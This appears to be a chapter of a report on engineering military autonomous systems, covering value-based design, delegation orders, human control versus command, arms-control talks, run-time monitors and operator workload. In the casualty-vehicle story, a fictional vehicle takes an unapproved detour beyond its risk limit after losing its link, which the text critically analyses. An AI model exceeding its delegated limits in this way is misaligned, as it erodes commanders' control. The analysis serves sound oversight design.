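| IEEE 7000 | Ranked values and a register that traces each requirement | Interviews, days of analysis, a trained value lead, access to suppliers' systems | A new system that puts lives at risk |
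| Value sensitive design | An account of the values at stake and how the design affects them | Research with users and others; the team has to build its own trace | Early research and prototypes |
| Australian tools | A list of risks with owners and dates, plus a plan for riskier programs | Reviews at each milestone; legal and ethical expertise | A defense project with a defined product |
| US toolkit | A record of how the project meets the American principles | Staff time throughout the project | An American program that needs a common format |

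The European Defence Agency goes further than this table by recommending value-based engineering for all systems, each under a named and certified value lead. That seems excessive for software that sorts spare parts. The recommendation is also not fully independent of the tank study, because Hofstetter co-wrote both papers. In Australia, Assaad and Hepworth proposed a systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI in a 2025 paper cited by Hepworth and colleagues, so the general idea of building ethics into ordinary engineering stages has support beyond the group around IEEE 7000.

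### Athena AI

Athena AI, a targeting aid from a Brisbane company of the same name, is one of the few military projects with a published account of this step. It alerts the operator when it identifies people or objects that an attacker may not target, such as civilians, people who are surrendering or injured, and protected symbols. Tara Roberson, Devitt and colleagues described the project in a 2022 case study.

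The developers made "improved ethical decision making" a core performance indicator when the project began in 2018. A former military legal officer wrote scenarios that required a difficult decision based on limited intelligence, and academics, defense scientists and industry reviewed them. The team used the scenarios to sketch the interface and set the rules the software had to apply. In workshops during 2019, philosophers, ethicists, lawyers and human-factors experts worked out with the engineers how AI could support the laws of war and what that might look like in code. They produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. The first entries in the project's risk matrix came from a data ethics questionnaire, and the team reviews the matrix at every milestone.

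Roberson and her co-authors list several results in the design. The screen shows the reasoning behind an assessment, including the AI's confidence and the probability of blast damage. The team can trace every neural network to its training data and to its results on footage it had not seen. The design leaves legal and ethical responsibility with people, so it requires training on when to trust the tool and when to cross-check it. Starting early also let the project prepare for legal review during design. Australia must review new weapons under Article 36 of a protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and these reviews usually come late in a purchase, when changes are difficult.

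The case study is good evidence that a small company can bring lawyers and ethicists into a weapons project and turn their advice into features. It does not show that operators who use Athena AI make fewer unlawful attacks, because it contains no error rates and no comparison with operators who work without the tool. Independent evaluation was still under way. One author worked for the company and four worked for the research center that helped design the tool's legal and ethical support, so they had reasons to see the project as a success. The project was also not an independent test of the Australian method, because some of the method's tools came out of it.

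### How the step fails

Teams often leave out people who are hard to reach. Hofstetter and Verbovszky note that civilians and opposing governments would have an interest in a crewless tank in combat, but they interviewed only ten German officers, a sample they call unrepresentative. Secrecy makes this worse, because an army can rarely show a new vehicle to the villagers it will drive past. A lawyer or aid worker with a security clearance could speak for the villagers, although less reliably than they could themselves.

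In other projects the analysis comes too late, and the team picks values that suit a finished design. The telemedicine start-up heard about its ethical problems a year into the project. According to Spiekermann and Winkler, the chief executive did not want to hear that rivalry among doctors could undermine the business. He spent another year in talks with doctors' associations, which declined to cooperate, and he gave up the ranking of doctors. This account comes from the people whose advice he ignored, but it is plausible. A defense program with a signed contract and a delivery date has even less room to change course. One sign of this problem is a register in which every value supports a feature the engineers had already planned. Value-based engineering also requires the team to be willing to abandon the system, so an analysis that could never lead to that decision is suspect.

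The hardest failure to detect is a system that meets a requirement without protecting the value behind it. Hofstetter and Verbovszky start from human dignity, a core value of the German armed forces, and derive the requirement that a person authorizes each shot. Their crewless tank would display the probability that the target is a legitimate enemy, such as 98.9 percent, and a countdown of the seconds in which firing is still useful. The officer would press a button to approve the shot. They conclude that this makes the ethics of an AI measurable. Testers can measure whether the countdown is accurate, but an officer who presses the button whenever the probability is above 95 percent still satisfies the requirement, and a countdown encourages that habit. A better requirement would measure the officer's judgment, for example by including wrong targets in exercises and counting how many the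 officer rejects.

Measures of the process have the same weakness. Spiekermann and Winkler suggest rating a project's "ethical maturity" by how many groups of values its design addresses, which rewards effort whether or not anyone benefits. They also report that value-based engineering detects ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development, but that figure comes from research by Spiekermann's own group, and finding a harm does not prevent it. They accept that some values are hard to measure and recommend also collecting people's experiences of the system. The European Defence Agency admits that the field lacks good indicators for ethical design and warns that self-assessment scores do not show a team how to improve from two out of five to four.

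Until better indicators exist, a team can ask an outsider to describe a machine that would pass every test but no medic would want to use. If the outsider can describe one, such as a machine whose alarm sounds every 30 seconds, the team needs another requirement.

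## Set the limits of what the machine may decide alone

A requirement such as the 30-second warning specifies how well the casualty vehicle must perform, but not what it may do by itself when a tree blocks the track. People settle that in a delegation, a statement of which decisions the machine may make and under what conditions. The designers and the certifying authority set outer limits for all missions, and the commander sets narrower limits for each one.

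### What a delegation contains

A commander who delegates a decision first states the goal and the actions the machine may take to reach it, then sets limits of place, time and risk in terms the machine can measure. A limit such as "stay within 200 meters of the track" works, but "avoid undue risk" leaves the designers to guess what the commander would have meant.

The delegation also lists which events the machine must report and which require it to wait for a decision. People blur the two in speech because a lieutenant can usually tell whether "let me know" means "ask me". The delegation has to spell out the difference, since the machine carries on after sending a report but waits after sending a request. It also covers what the machine does when it cannot reach anyone.

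Time limits need particular care because targets can move after a commander approves an attack. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the commander's approval still applies to each of them. If the tanks can drive at 30 kilometers an hour, after 20 minutes they could be anywhere within 10 kilometers, an area of about 314 square kilometers. After 5 minutes, the area is about 20 square kilometers. If the approval lapses after a few minutes, or once the formation breaks up, the drones cannot go on to search the larger area for anything that looks like a tank.

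### The casualty mission

In Hepworth and colleagues' story of the casualty vehicle, a commander delegates a mission to a machine. The story is fictional and so is not evidence, but it is detailed enough to test the commander's order.

The vehicle offers three routes. The first is the fastest, but it crosses open ground, where the enemy is most likely to see the vehicle and may fire on the rest of the unit as well. The second runs off-road under trees, with a moderate risk of detection and a fair chance of debris. The third is the best hidden, but it is steep, narrow and slow, and might drain the vehicle's energy. The commander compares travel time, exposure, energy use and the chance of a breakdown, then picks the route under the trees.

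The order puts concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above "nominal limits". If leaving the planned route adds more than 5 percent to the expected travel time, it must "notify me with a recommendation". The vehicle repeats the mission, the route and the main constraints to confirm that it has understood.

On the way, the ground is drier than expected and the vehicle raises dust. It slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2 to 3 percent to the journey, and tells the commander, who agrees. Then it finds a fallen tree across the track. Every way around breaks the limit, so the vehicle proposes a detour that adds 7 percent and raises the risk of a breakdown, and reports that the patient is stable. The message does not get through, so the vehicle sends another saying it is in a dead zone and is starting the detour immediately. The commander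 receives the news when the vehicle is partway around, notes that it has exceeded its risk threshold to serve the larger intent, and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues count this as disciplined initiative, which a commander would expect from a human subordinate. They have a good case. The order called for a notification, which the vehicle tried to send, and did not clearly require permission. Waiting beside the tree would have delayed the patient too, so no option met the time limit. The vehicle also kept to the priority on concealment.

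Most of the case against the verdict comes from the same chapter. Hepworth and colleagues describe the vehicle as seeking guidance on actions beyond its approved limits, and they call the detour "originally unapproved". If the vehicle needed an answer, it took the detour without one. A stable patient could probably have waited another minute while the vehicle tried the radio again. The commander's approval doesn't settle the matter, because by then turning back would have taken longer than going on.

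The most reasonable conclusion is that the vehicle kept to the intent, but that the order gave it no clear authority to act without an answer. Doctrine gives human subordinates that authority by making initiative a duty, but someone has to decide in advance what a machine may do without an answer. In the story, losing the link moves the vehicle to a higher level of autonomy and relaxes the commander's constraints. A designer must have chosen that rule, but the vehicle's confirmation of the order does not alert the commander to it.

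The rule is also dangerous to apply generally, because an enemy could loosen the limits on a machine by jamming its radio link. That hardly matters when the machine is choosing a track through the woods, but on an armed vehicle it could give the weapon more freedom to fire. Losing the link should never give a machine powers that the commander has not already granted for that case.

### A better order

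The order had smaller faults too. Its 5 percent limit applied to changes of route, so it did not clearly cover time lost by driving slowly. It also left open whether separate delays should be added together. If the detour's 7 percent is added to the earlier slowdown, the total is 9 or 10 percent. The table compares the order with a fuller one, using invented numbers and a planned journey of 60 minutes.

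| Part | Order in the story | Better order |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get the soldier to surgery, stay hidden, avoid delay | The same, arriving within 75 minutes |
| Permitted actions | Follow the chosen route and work out the details | Change speed, go around obstacles, use any track in a marked corridor |
| Place | The chosen route | The corridor, staying 500 meters from the village |
| Time | 5 percent, for changes of route | 5 percent in total, whatever the cause |
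| Risk | Exposure within "nominal limits" | No more than 30 seconds at a time on open ground |
| Report and carry on | Unclear, since "notify" could mean report or ask | Any change of route, any warning about the patient |
| Ask and wait | Unclear | Total delay above 5 percent, or any need to leave the corridor |
| No link | Not covered | Wait one minute under cover, then continue inside the corridor with a total delay of up to 15 percent; if that is impossible, go to the nearest marked aid post |

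Under this order, the vehicle would have lost up to 1.8 minutes to the dust, 4.2 minutes to the detour and one minute to waiting for an answer. The total of 7 minutes is just under 12 percent, so the vehicle could have made the same detour with clear authority. The order would have delayed the patient by one extra minute.

The people who know what each limit protects should set it. A surgeon can estimate how long the patient can wait, which is a better basis for a time limit than a round number. A commander under fire cannot write eight rows of instructions, so the unit needs to prepare most of the order in advance and leave only a few values to fill in. Even then, the order won't cover every situation, such as the vehicle meeting refugees on the only track.

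### Control or command

The casualty story is part of a larger argument about how people should govern military machines. The established answer is meaningful human control, a phrase that grew out of concern about weapons that might roam a wide area for long periods without a supervisor. It has no agreed definition, and the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons has moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Hepworth and colleagues, drawing on reviews by Merel Ekelhof and Amanda Eklund, list four elements that definitions tend to share:

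- Operators have enough training, experience and clear information to make informed decisions about the system and its surroundings.
- A person can intervene in time, whether by changing the system's settings, switching it off or stopping it from engaging a particular target.
- Good design and extensive testing make the system predictable and reliable.
- A framework of accountability covers the system from its conception to its retirement.

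The best argument for human control is that circumstances change after a machine sets off. A soldier can surrender in a second, and a family can walk into a street that was empty at launch. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, says that under the law of armed conflict, people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot pass that judgment to a machine.

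*Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies published between 2013 and 2023, reports that attempts to turn rules of engagement and the laws of war into code have mostly failed, and that no practical method reproduces the judgment of whether expected civilian harm is proportionate. AI has improved greatly since then, so the review's remarks about weak object recognition are less reliable. But better object recognition does not determine how many civilian deaths would be proportionate when destroying a bridge.

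Human control is also more practical than its critics suggest. The ICRC finds that almost all autonomous weapons in use have a human operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene, although mines are an obvious exception.

The best argument for meaningful human command is that supervision will sometimes be impossible. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why armed forces want autonomy: the link may fail, events may move too fast, and there may be too many robots for the available operators. Once jamming cuts the link, even a closely supervised machine is on its own, and it will behave better if somebody planned for that. Command also fits how armies already assign responsibility, which is to the person who gave the order rather than the person nearest the controls.

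Hepworth and colleagues exaggerate the distance between the two ideas. They complain that control implies micromanagement, yet their own definition of control does not require remote control. Van Diggelen and colleagues, who support meaningful human control, count decisions made before a mission as part of it. The real disagreement is whether a person must be able to step in while the machine is acting.

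There is little evidence so far that machines can be commanded in this way. In 2020, Robert Bunker judged that machines could only partly meet the mission command principles of shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four answers to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative. They rely partly on the casualty story, which is weak evidence because they invented the vehicle's success. They also cite recent advances in AI, which are a much better reason, but their conclusion still needs to be tested with real vehicles and real jamming.

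A program can use command for some of a machine's decisions and control for others. Command suits decisions where waiting does more harm than a wrong choice, such as picking a way around a tree. Control is better for decisions like whether to shoot at a figure on a roof, where a wrong choice is irreversible and its victims are people outside the unit.

### Deciding in advance

Both ideas need a way for people to make decisions in advance. Devitt, who led the report on the Australian method, proposed one in a 2023 paper that introduced the term "meaningful human command". She modeled it on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they want in case they later cannot speak for themselves. In an "advance control directive", as Hepworth and colleagues summarize it, people set out well-bounded actions that an autonomous system may take across a range of scenarios. People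 then don't have to intervene constantly, but the system's actions still trace back to a human decision.

The comparison with medical directives is helpful because a directive lets people do the hard thinking before the emergency. A naval staff could spend weeks with lawyers deciding what a ship's defenses may do in ten seconds. The comparison is weaker in other respects, because a patient's directive binds only the patient, while a commander's may determine what happens to villagers who never agreed to it. Doctors can also recognize when a directive did not anticipate the case at hand, while a machine may apply it anyway.

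Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organization TNO describe a trade-off between time and information. Deciding early allows more time for moral deliberation but relies on less accurate information about the situation. Deciding on the spot allows the use of better information, if it reaches the person, but often leaves too little time. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand while keeping the ability to adjust at the last minute.

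They also offer ten "team design patterns", reusable ways of dividing tasks between people and machines. The patterns separate moral tasks, which involve decisions that affect human values, from other tasks. To keep meaningful human control, people make every moral decision, although a machine may carry out a decision that people made earlier. The table applies the most useful patterns to the casualty vehicle.

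| Pattern | Example | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| A person watches the machine and takes over when a moral question comes up | The commander sees the fallen tree on video and chooses the detour | Needs a working link and an alert observer |
| A person makes the moral decision beforehand and the machine carries it out | The commander puts concealment ahead of speed | Something unforeseen happens |
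| Several people make decisions beforehand | A surgeon sets the time limit and the commander sets the corridor | Their limits may conflict |
| A person decides beforehand and again at the last moment | The commander approves the route and then each long detour | Needs a link at the critical moment |
| The machine recognizes a moral question and passes it to a person | The vehicle detects people on the track and asks what to do | It may miss the question |
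| The machine makes the moral decision | The vehicle weighs the patient's life against the unit's safety | Many people deny that this is human control |

In these terms, the vehicle in the story started with decisions made beforehand and a last-minute check, then decided for itself when the check became impossible. The patterns let a team see that change on paper and ask what happens in each pattern when there is no link.

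Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that the patterns do not guarantee control. A person who suddenly has to take over may have neither the time nor the information to do it well, and then gets the blame for a design fault. It can also be hard to tell whether a machine is carrying out a decision or making one. The machine decides more when its target is described more loosely. A guided torpedo that hits its assigned ship is clearly carrying out a decision. A naval mine that explodes when it recognizes a type of ship by its sound has a little more freedom, and an uncrewed boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has much more.

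There is little evidence on how soldiers like working this way. Van Diggelen and colleagues put eight soldiers on a treadmill in virtual reality, where they searched for victims of an explosion with unarmed, dog-shaped robots of a kind the team imagined might exist in about eight years. Some of the soldiers said that human control was important but should not add to their workload, for instance by making them approve many of the robots' actions. In response, the team added a requirement to limit communication. A simulation with eight people cannot show that control works in combat, but the soldiers' complaint suggests that orders should not put too many events in the "ask and wait" row.

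### Weapons that some would rule out

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks no delegation is acceptable for some weapons, and it wants a treaty with two prohibitions. The first covers autonomous weapons whose workings and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. The ICRC expects this to include certain swarms and weapons whose machine-learning software changes during an attack. The second covers autonomous weapons designed or used to target people.

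Its legal argument starts from how these weapons work. Once activated, they strike when sensor readings match a general target profile, so the user does not know exactly who or what they will hit, or when. The commander must therefore make sure beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and time in which the weapon is active. This may be feasible when the target is a warship on the open sea, because a warship remains a military target. But a person's status can change within seconds through injury or surrender, and no profile captures every way of surrendering.

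The Red Cross would allow other autonomous weapons within strict limits. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as radars and missiles, and only where no civilians are present. The rules would also limit the area, the duration and the number of engagements. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time. Where that is not feasible, the weapon would have to destroy or neutralize itself. These proposals do not cover the casualty vehicle, because the Red Cross's definition of autonomous weapons excludes machines that are autonomous only in functions such as navigation.

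Van Diggelen and colleagues object to a ban on all weapons that lack meaningful human control. Such control depends on the people, the machine and the setting together, so inspectors would have no component to look for, as they do with a banned chemical. A ban could also lead to more deaths among soldiers if they are sent into a line of fire in place of a robot. They prefer to restrict autonomy by context. For example, Goalkeeper, a naval gun that shoots down missiles, fires autonomously only in open water against fast incoming missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm.

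These are better arguments against a sweeping ban than against the Red Cross, whose limits would permit much the same use of Goalkeeper. Van Diggelen and colleagues even accept that some very harmful and unpredictable systems would be unacceptable in any context. A harder objection for the Red Cross to answer is that a rule against targeting people would protect them only when they are on foot, because a machine could still attack a tank and kill its crew. The Red Cross can reply that a tank's legal status is more stable than a person's, which is true but will not satisfy anyone who objects to machines killing people at all.

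Rivals may also not comply. The ICRC's most encouraging precedent is the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed before anyone had used them in battle. It admits that efforts to eliminate anti-personnel mines have suffered because military powers will not give them up before their adversaries do. Autonomous weapons now look more like mines than lasers in this respect. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia deployed a drone in February 2025 that can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. It is probably too late to ban the whole class before its use, but states could still agree on narrower rules on targeting people.

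### The UN talks after November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on November 21, 2026, they failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on these weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

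They gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument instead. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The Red Cross responds that states disagree about what existing law requires, so writing the rules down would at least let engineers and commanders know what they have to follow.

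Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a text shown at about 2 a.m. would have had states "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone, reportedly because Russia objected to both. Løvold favors a treaty and thinks supporters should now pursue one elsewhere. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". Both views are understandable, since the experts now have a text to write but any major power can still veto it.

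Three days later, the president of the Red Cross argued before the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

A program designing a weapon now faces uncertainty until at least the end of 2028. In the meantime, national rules apply, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. The program would be prudent to build the weapon so that its owner can later narrow the types of target, the area and the duration without redesigning it.

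### Engineering that enforces the limits

Only doctrine and policy keep armed forces from using some weapons at their full autonomy, according to Just Security. A unit under pressure can quickly drop these limits. Limits built into the machine are harder to ignore. Anduril's Altius drones, for example, could by some measures carry out a whole attack alone, but both their design and their operating procedures reportedly leave the final decision on each target to an operator.

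The main tool for enforcing a limit is a run-time monitor, a small program that checks the machine's behavior while it operates. The software that plans the casualty vehicle's route may be a large neural network that nobody can test in every situation. The monitor compares each planned movement with a few fixed limits, such as the edge of the corridor or the maximum speed. If a movement would break a limit, the monitor blocks it and switches the vehicle to a simple backup controller. Engineers can test the monitor and the backup far more thoroughly than the planner because they do much less.

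A monitor has to act before the vehicle reaches the limit. Suppose the vehicle drives straight toward the edge of its corridor at 10 meters a second, has a position error of up to 5 meters, takes half a second to react, and brakes at 3 meters per second squared. It needs 5 meters for the position error, 5 for the reaction, and 10² ÷ (2 × 3), or about 17, for braking. The monitor must act when the vehicle is about 27 meters from the edge.

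If jamming increases the position error to 50 meters, the vehicle needs about 72 meters of margin. In a corridor that extends 50 meters on either side of the track, it can no longer confirm that it is inside. Driving more slowly does not help, because the position error alone uses up the whole margin. The vehicle needs another way to find its position, such as matching camera images to a map. The monitor should also have its own source of position data, since a false satellite signal would otherwise give both the planner and the monitor a wrong position.

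Monitors can enforce only limits that sensors can measure, such as distance, speed, elapsed time and the number of shots. They cannot enforce "Do not cause disproportionate harm", for the reasons that Cools and Maathuis found in the literature, so people have to make that judgment themselves or translate it beforehand into narrower limits of place and time.

Degraded modes deal with partial failures. If the vehicle loses one camera, it might continue at half speed. If it loses its radio, it might follow the "no link" row of its order. If it can no longer detect obstacles, it might creep to the nearest cover and transmit its location. Each mode needs its own limits and tests, including tests of combined faults, because a shell that damages the camera may well damage the radio too.

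With an override, a person replaces one of the machine's decisions and lets it continue, while a shutdown ends its autonomous operation. Both need protection against an enemy who imitates the commander's signal. A remote override also depends on current information. If a vehicle is moving at 10 meters a second, a two-second delay leaves the operator steering by a picture taken 20 meters back, which may not show a ditch the vehicle has already reached. A physical switch on the vehicle avoids the delay, but someone has to be next to the vehicle to use it.

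IEEE 7009, a 2024 standard, is meant to give developers of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems procedures for building fail-safe mechanisms and for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system fails safely. This gives buyers something more definite to ask for than a promise that the machine has an off switch. But no general standard can determine which state is safe on a particular mission, and teams often assume too quickly that it is safe for the machine to stop.

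### When stopping is dangerous

For a weapon, shutting down is usually safe. As early as 1907, states agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them, and the ICRC would apply the same idea to autonomous weapons that nobody can deactivate. But if a ship's missile defense shuts down during an attack, the crew may die.

Stopping means something different for each machine. A small quadcopter can land, but an airplane that switches off its engine comes down wherever it is. A supply truck that halts on a narrow bridge blocks every vehicle behind it. If the casualty vehicle halts after its radio has failed, nobody knows where to look for the patient.

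A team can use rough numbers to compare stopping with driving on. Suppose each minute of delay adds 1 percentage point to the patient's risk of dying, and driving on without a link adds 4 points because nobody can help if the vehicle gets stuck. Stopping is then better only if the link returns within four minutes. If jamming usually lasts 20 minutes, the vehicle should drive on. For a patient with a broken leg, the risk from delay might be a hundred times smaller, and waiting under cover would be better.

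The safe response to a failure depends on the passenger, the place and how long the failure is likely to last. Designers cannot know these when they write the software, but they can give the vehicle several tested responses, such as halting, hiding, going on and turning back, and require the commander to select one before departure. If the commander selects none, the vehicle should not leave, because stopping may be dangerous once it is under way.

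## Design the system around the people who will use it

A commander may have to write the casualty vehicle's order at three in the morning, in gloves, over a radio link that keeps dropping. If the equipment makes this difficult, the commander may enter the wrong limits or skip them. Human-centered design tries to prevent this by repeatedly studying the people who will use the system and testing it with them. Its main standard, ISO 9241-210, describes a cycle of four activities: study the users and their setting, state what they need, produce a design, and evaluate it against those needs. The team repeats any activity that the evaluation shows was inadequate.

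The cycle aims at usability, which a companion standard, ISO 9241-11, divides into three parts. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users reach their goals, so an interface that leads a commander to send the vehicle to the wrong aid post is ineffective. Efficiency is how much time and effort the result takes. Satisfaction is how people respond to using the system, including whether they would willingly use it again. All three depend on the user, the goal and where the work happens, so a tablet that works well in an office may be useless in the rain.

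### The cycle in the field

Studying the setting where a system will be used mainly improves effectiveness, because a system designed for the wrong conditions fails even if it is good in other ways. Hepworth and colleagues list injury, impaired senses and mental exhaustion among the stresses on military users. They also note that a team leader may die during a mission, so the vehicle's next user may be a private who has only watched someone else operate it.

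Some problems appear only outdoors. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a robot swarm whose virtual-reality hand controllers worked badly in the cold. By the final trial, its commanders were keeping the controllers inside their clothes or using hand warmers.

The team should also measure the speed of the radio link. At 2,400 bits a second, a 100-kilobyte photograph takes more than five minutes to send, while a 100-byte status message takes a third of a second. A commander on that link needs an interface that works without pictures.

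Stating users' needs improves efficiency by limiting time and effort. For example, a stated need might be, "A medic in winter gloves who has been awake for 24 hours can load a patient and start a prepared mission within 90 seconds, without help." MIL-STD-1472, the US military's human engineering standard, specifies many physical details, such as the size and spacing of controls for gloved hands and the loads that people can lift. Testing is still necessary because a control panel can meet these specifications and still confuse people.

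The design can start as a paper mock-up. For this commander, it would probably have a few large physical switches, the unit's prepared order, and a screen that keeps its place when the user drops it to take cover. Having the vehicle repeat the order back would also help catch mistakes that tired people miss.

Testing improves all three parts of usability, and small tests are enough to begin with. A test with five users has an 87 percent chance of revealing a fault that affects one user in three, but only a 10 percent chance of revealing one that affects one in 50. Small tests are also weak evidence that a design works. Even if all ten medics in a test start the mission correctly, the true failure rate could be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

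*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) shows how testing changes a design. The team built a headset display that lets one person supervise a fleet of drones on a miniature model of a city. In early versions, selecting a drone made the view center on it, rotate, zoom in and follow it. This made it quicker to take control of the drone, but pilots said they lost track of the rest of the mission, so the team switched to a gentler zoom. The pilots also needed more than the miniature city, so the team added a flat map and a status board.

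### Dividing a task between person and machine

*Coactive Design*, by Matthew Johnson and colleagues (2014), offers a method for dividing a task between a person and a machine, which the ISO cycle does not. The method is based on the assumption that people and robots depend on one another even in work that the robot can mostly do alone. For each part of a task, the designer asks whether each side can observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it. This applies in both directions, so the vehicle also needs a way to detect whether the commander has seen its message.

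The designer breaks the task into subtasks and lists the abilities each one requires. For each ability, the designer rates whether the machine can do the work reliably, can do it with some risk of failure, needs help, or cannot do it at all. The designer then asks what the person could add, and repeats the exercise with the person doing the work and the machine helping. Each useful combination leads to requirements for the interface. The table uses invented ratings to show half of such an analysis, with the casualty vehicle doing the work when a fallen tree blocks the track.

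| Subtask | Vehicle | What the commander can add | What the interface must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the obstacle | Can do it, but sometimes mistakes tall grass for a barrier | Recognizes grass in a picture | Observe: a small still image. Direct: a "drive through" command |
| Find ways around | Can do it reliably, using its map | Knows about mines laid that morning | Observe: the possible routes. Direct: a way to mark forbidden ground |
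| Choose a detour | Needs help if the delay exceeds its limit | Can accept a longer delay | Predict: the delay and risk on each route. Direct: approve or reject |
| Drive the detour | Can do it, but may get stuck | Can send soldiers to free it | Observe: its position. Predict: its arrival time. Direct: halt |

The analysis separates help that the machine needs from help that only improves the result. The vehicle can manage without a person checking its picture, although it may detour unnecessarily around some grass. It cannot approve its own delay, so when the link is poor it should send the request for approval before the picture.

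Johnson's team used the method to prepare for a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and finished first of 26 teams. Contestants guided a simulated humanoid robot through disaster tasks. The result is encouraging, but it may reflect the programmers' skill rather than the method. The ratings are also the designers' own estimates, so a team needs to check them in trials.

Designers who expect a machine to work alone may see little reason to plan for human help. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a robot team that its developers built for another DARPA contest, expecting it to explore underground on its own. At the first contest event, the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong type of object or the wrong location. The developers later added a joystick and a way to set destinations by hand. As the fleet grew, they found that seemingly small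 improvements to the supervisor's tools greatly reduced the workload.

### Measuring workload and usability

The most common measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Higher scores are worse on all six, including performance. The original method weights the scales by how much each matters for the task, but many researchers use the unweighted average.

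*HORUS* (2025) compares a mixed-reality interface for managing several robots with ordinary remote control, on scales from 1 to 5. The interface's users gave average ratings of 3.1 for mental demand, 1.8 for physical demand, 2.1 for time pressure, 2.9 for performance, 3.1 for effort and 1.6 for frustration. The average of these six ratings is a workload of 2.43, practically the same as the 2.48 for remote control.

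On average, the new interface required more thought (3.1 against 2.5) but caused less frustration (1.6 against 2.5), a trade-off that a team looking only at the overall score would have missed. Its users tended to send the robots to different areas, while people using remote control often worked with one robot at a time.

The System Usability Scale asks users how far they agree, from 1 to 5, with ten statements that are alternately positive and negative. The scorer subtracts 1 from each answer to a positive statement, subtracts each answer to a negative statement from 5, adds up the results and multiplies the total by 2.5. A medic who answers 4 to every positive statement and 2 to every negative one gets 10 × 3 × 2.5 = 75 out of 100. The average score across many products is about 68.

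Workload and usability scores can conflict. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), a study of long-distance robot control, participants reported a low workload but gave the system a below-average usability score. A program should therefore use both, along with direct measures such as errors and completion times.

Questionnaires also depend on people having time to answer. Adams and colleagues asked their swarm commanders for ratings about every ten minutes. During one difficult shift, a distraction prevented the only planned rating that coincided with a high workload. They also estimated workload from wearable sensors, but stress registered as exertion. One commander who was barely moving received physical workload scores as high as 62.8 on a scale where 60 counts as overload.

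### How many robots one person can handle

Armies hope that one person will eventually supervise many robots. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich published fan-out, the standard rough estimate of how many robots one person can handle. Fan-out is neglect time (how long a robot can work acceptably without attention) divided by interaction time (how long the operator must then spend on it), plus one. With 50 seconds of neglect time and 10 seconds of interaction time, it is 50 ÷ 10 + 1 = 6 robots, because the operator can spend 10 seconds on each of five others while the first works alone.

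This leaves the operator no spare time and assumes that the robots need attention in turn. Suppose instead that each of the six needs attention at random times, for an average of 10 seconds per minute. At any given moment, there is a 26 percent chance that at least two need it at the same time, and the resulting delays make the overlap worse. With three robots, the chance is about 7 percent.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on teaching robots manual tasks, similarly cautions that its estimates of operator workload are only averages. Ten robots would keep one operator busy 8.5 to 30.8 percent of the time, depending on the task, but these figures don't show the maximum number of simultaneous alerts or the longest waiting time.

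People also need time to remember what each robot was doing. If that adds 5 seconds to every interaction, the estimate falls to 50 ÷ 15 + 1, or about four robots. In war, several robots are also likely to have problems at once, because one jammer or smoke bank can affect the whole group. The formula is still useful for comparing designs. For instance, doubling the time a robot can work alone raises the estimate exactly as much as halving the interaction time.

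### Swarm trials

The largest field evidence comes from DARPA's OFFSET program, which tested swarms of small air and ground robots at military training towns. In the final trial, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, Adams and colleagues collected data from two swarm commanders over 12 shifts, some of which used only simulated vehicles. They conclude emphatically that a single person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

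The commanders could do this because they rarely steered individual vehicles. In the Oregon State University interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares their commands to the plays that a quarterback calls and adjusts. A commander could order surveillance of a building and let the software pick suitable drones. When a drone's battery ran low, the software could send a replacement.

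Each workload estimate covered five seconds, and 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates (3.1 percent) showed overload, which is about half an hour in 17 hours. On November 16, a commander deployed 103 different vehicles during a two-hour shift, though some were simulated and not all were active at once. DARPA's invited guests watched the first 35 minutes, when the commander gave extra orders to clear traffic jams that the vehicles would normally have had time to resolve themselves. Overload reached 16 percent of the estimates in that period and fell below 5 percent afterwards.

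The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It came the next day, when the communications network kept failing and the team had restarted the system with only 30 simulated vehicles. Troubleshooting was evidently harder work than supervising a large, working swarm. One commander also felt "red lined" when the automatic allocation of vehicles was unreliable. The software had been mixing real and simulated drones, and picking the wrong one by hand could have endangered the safety crew.

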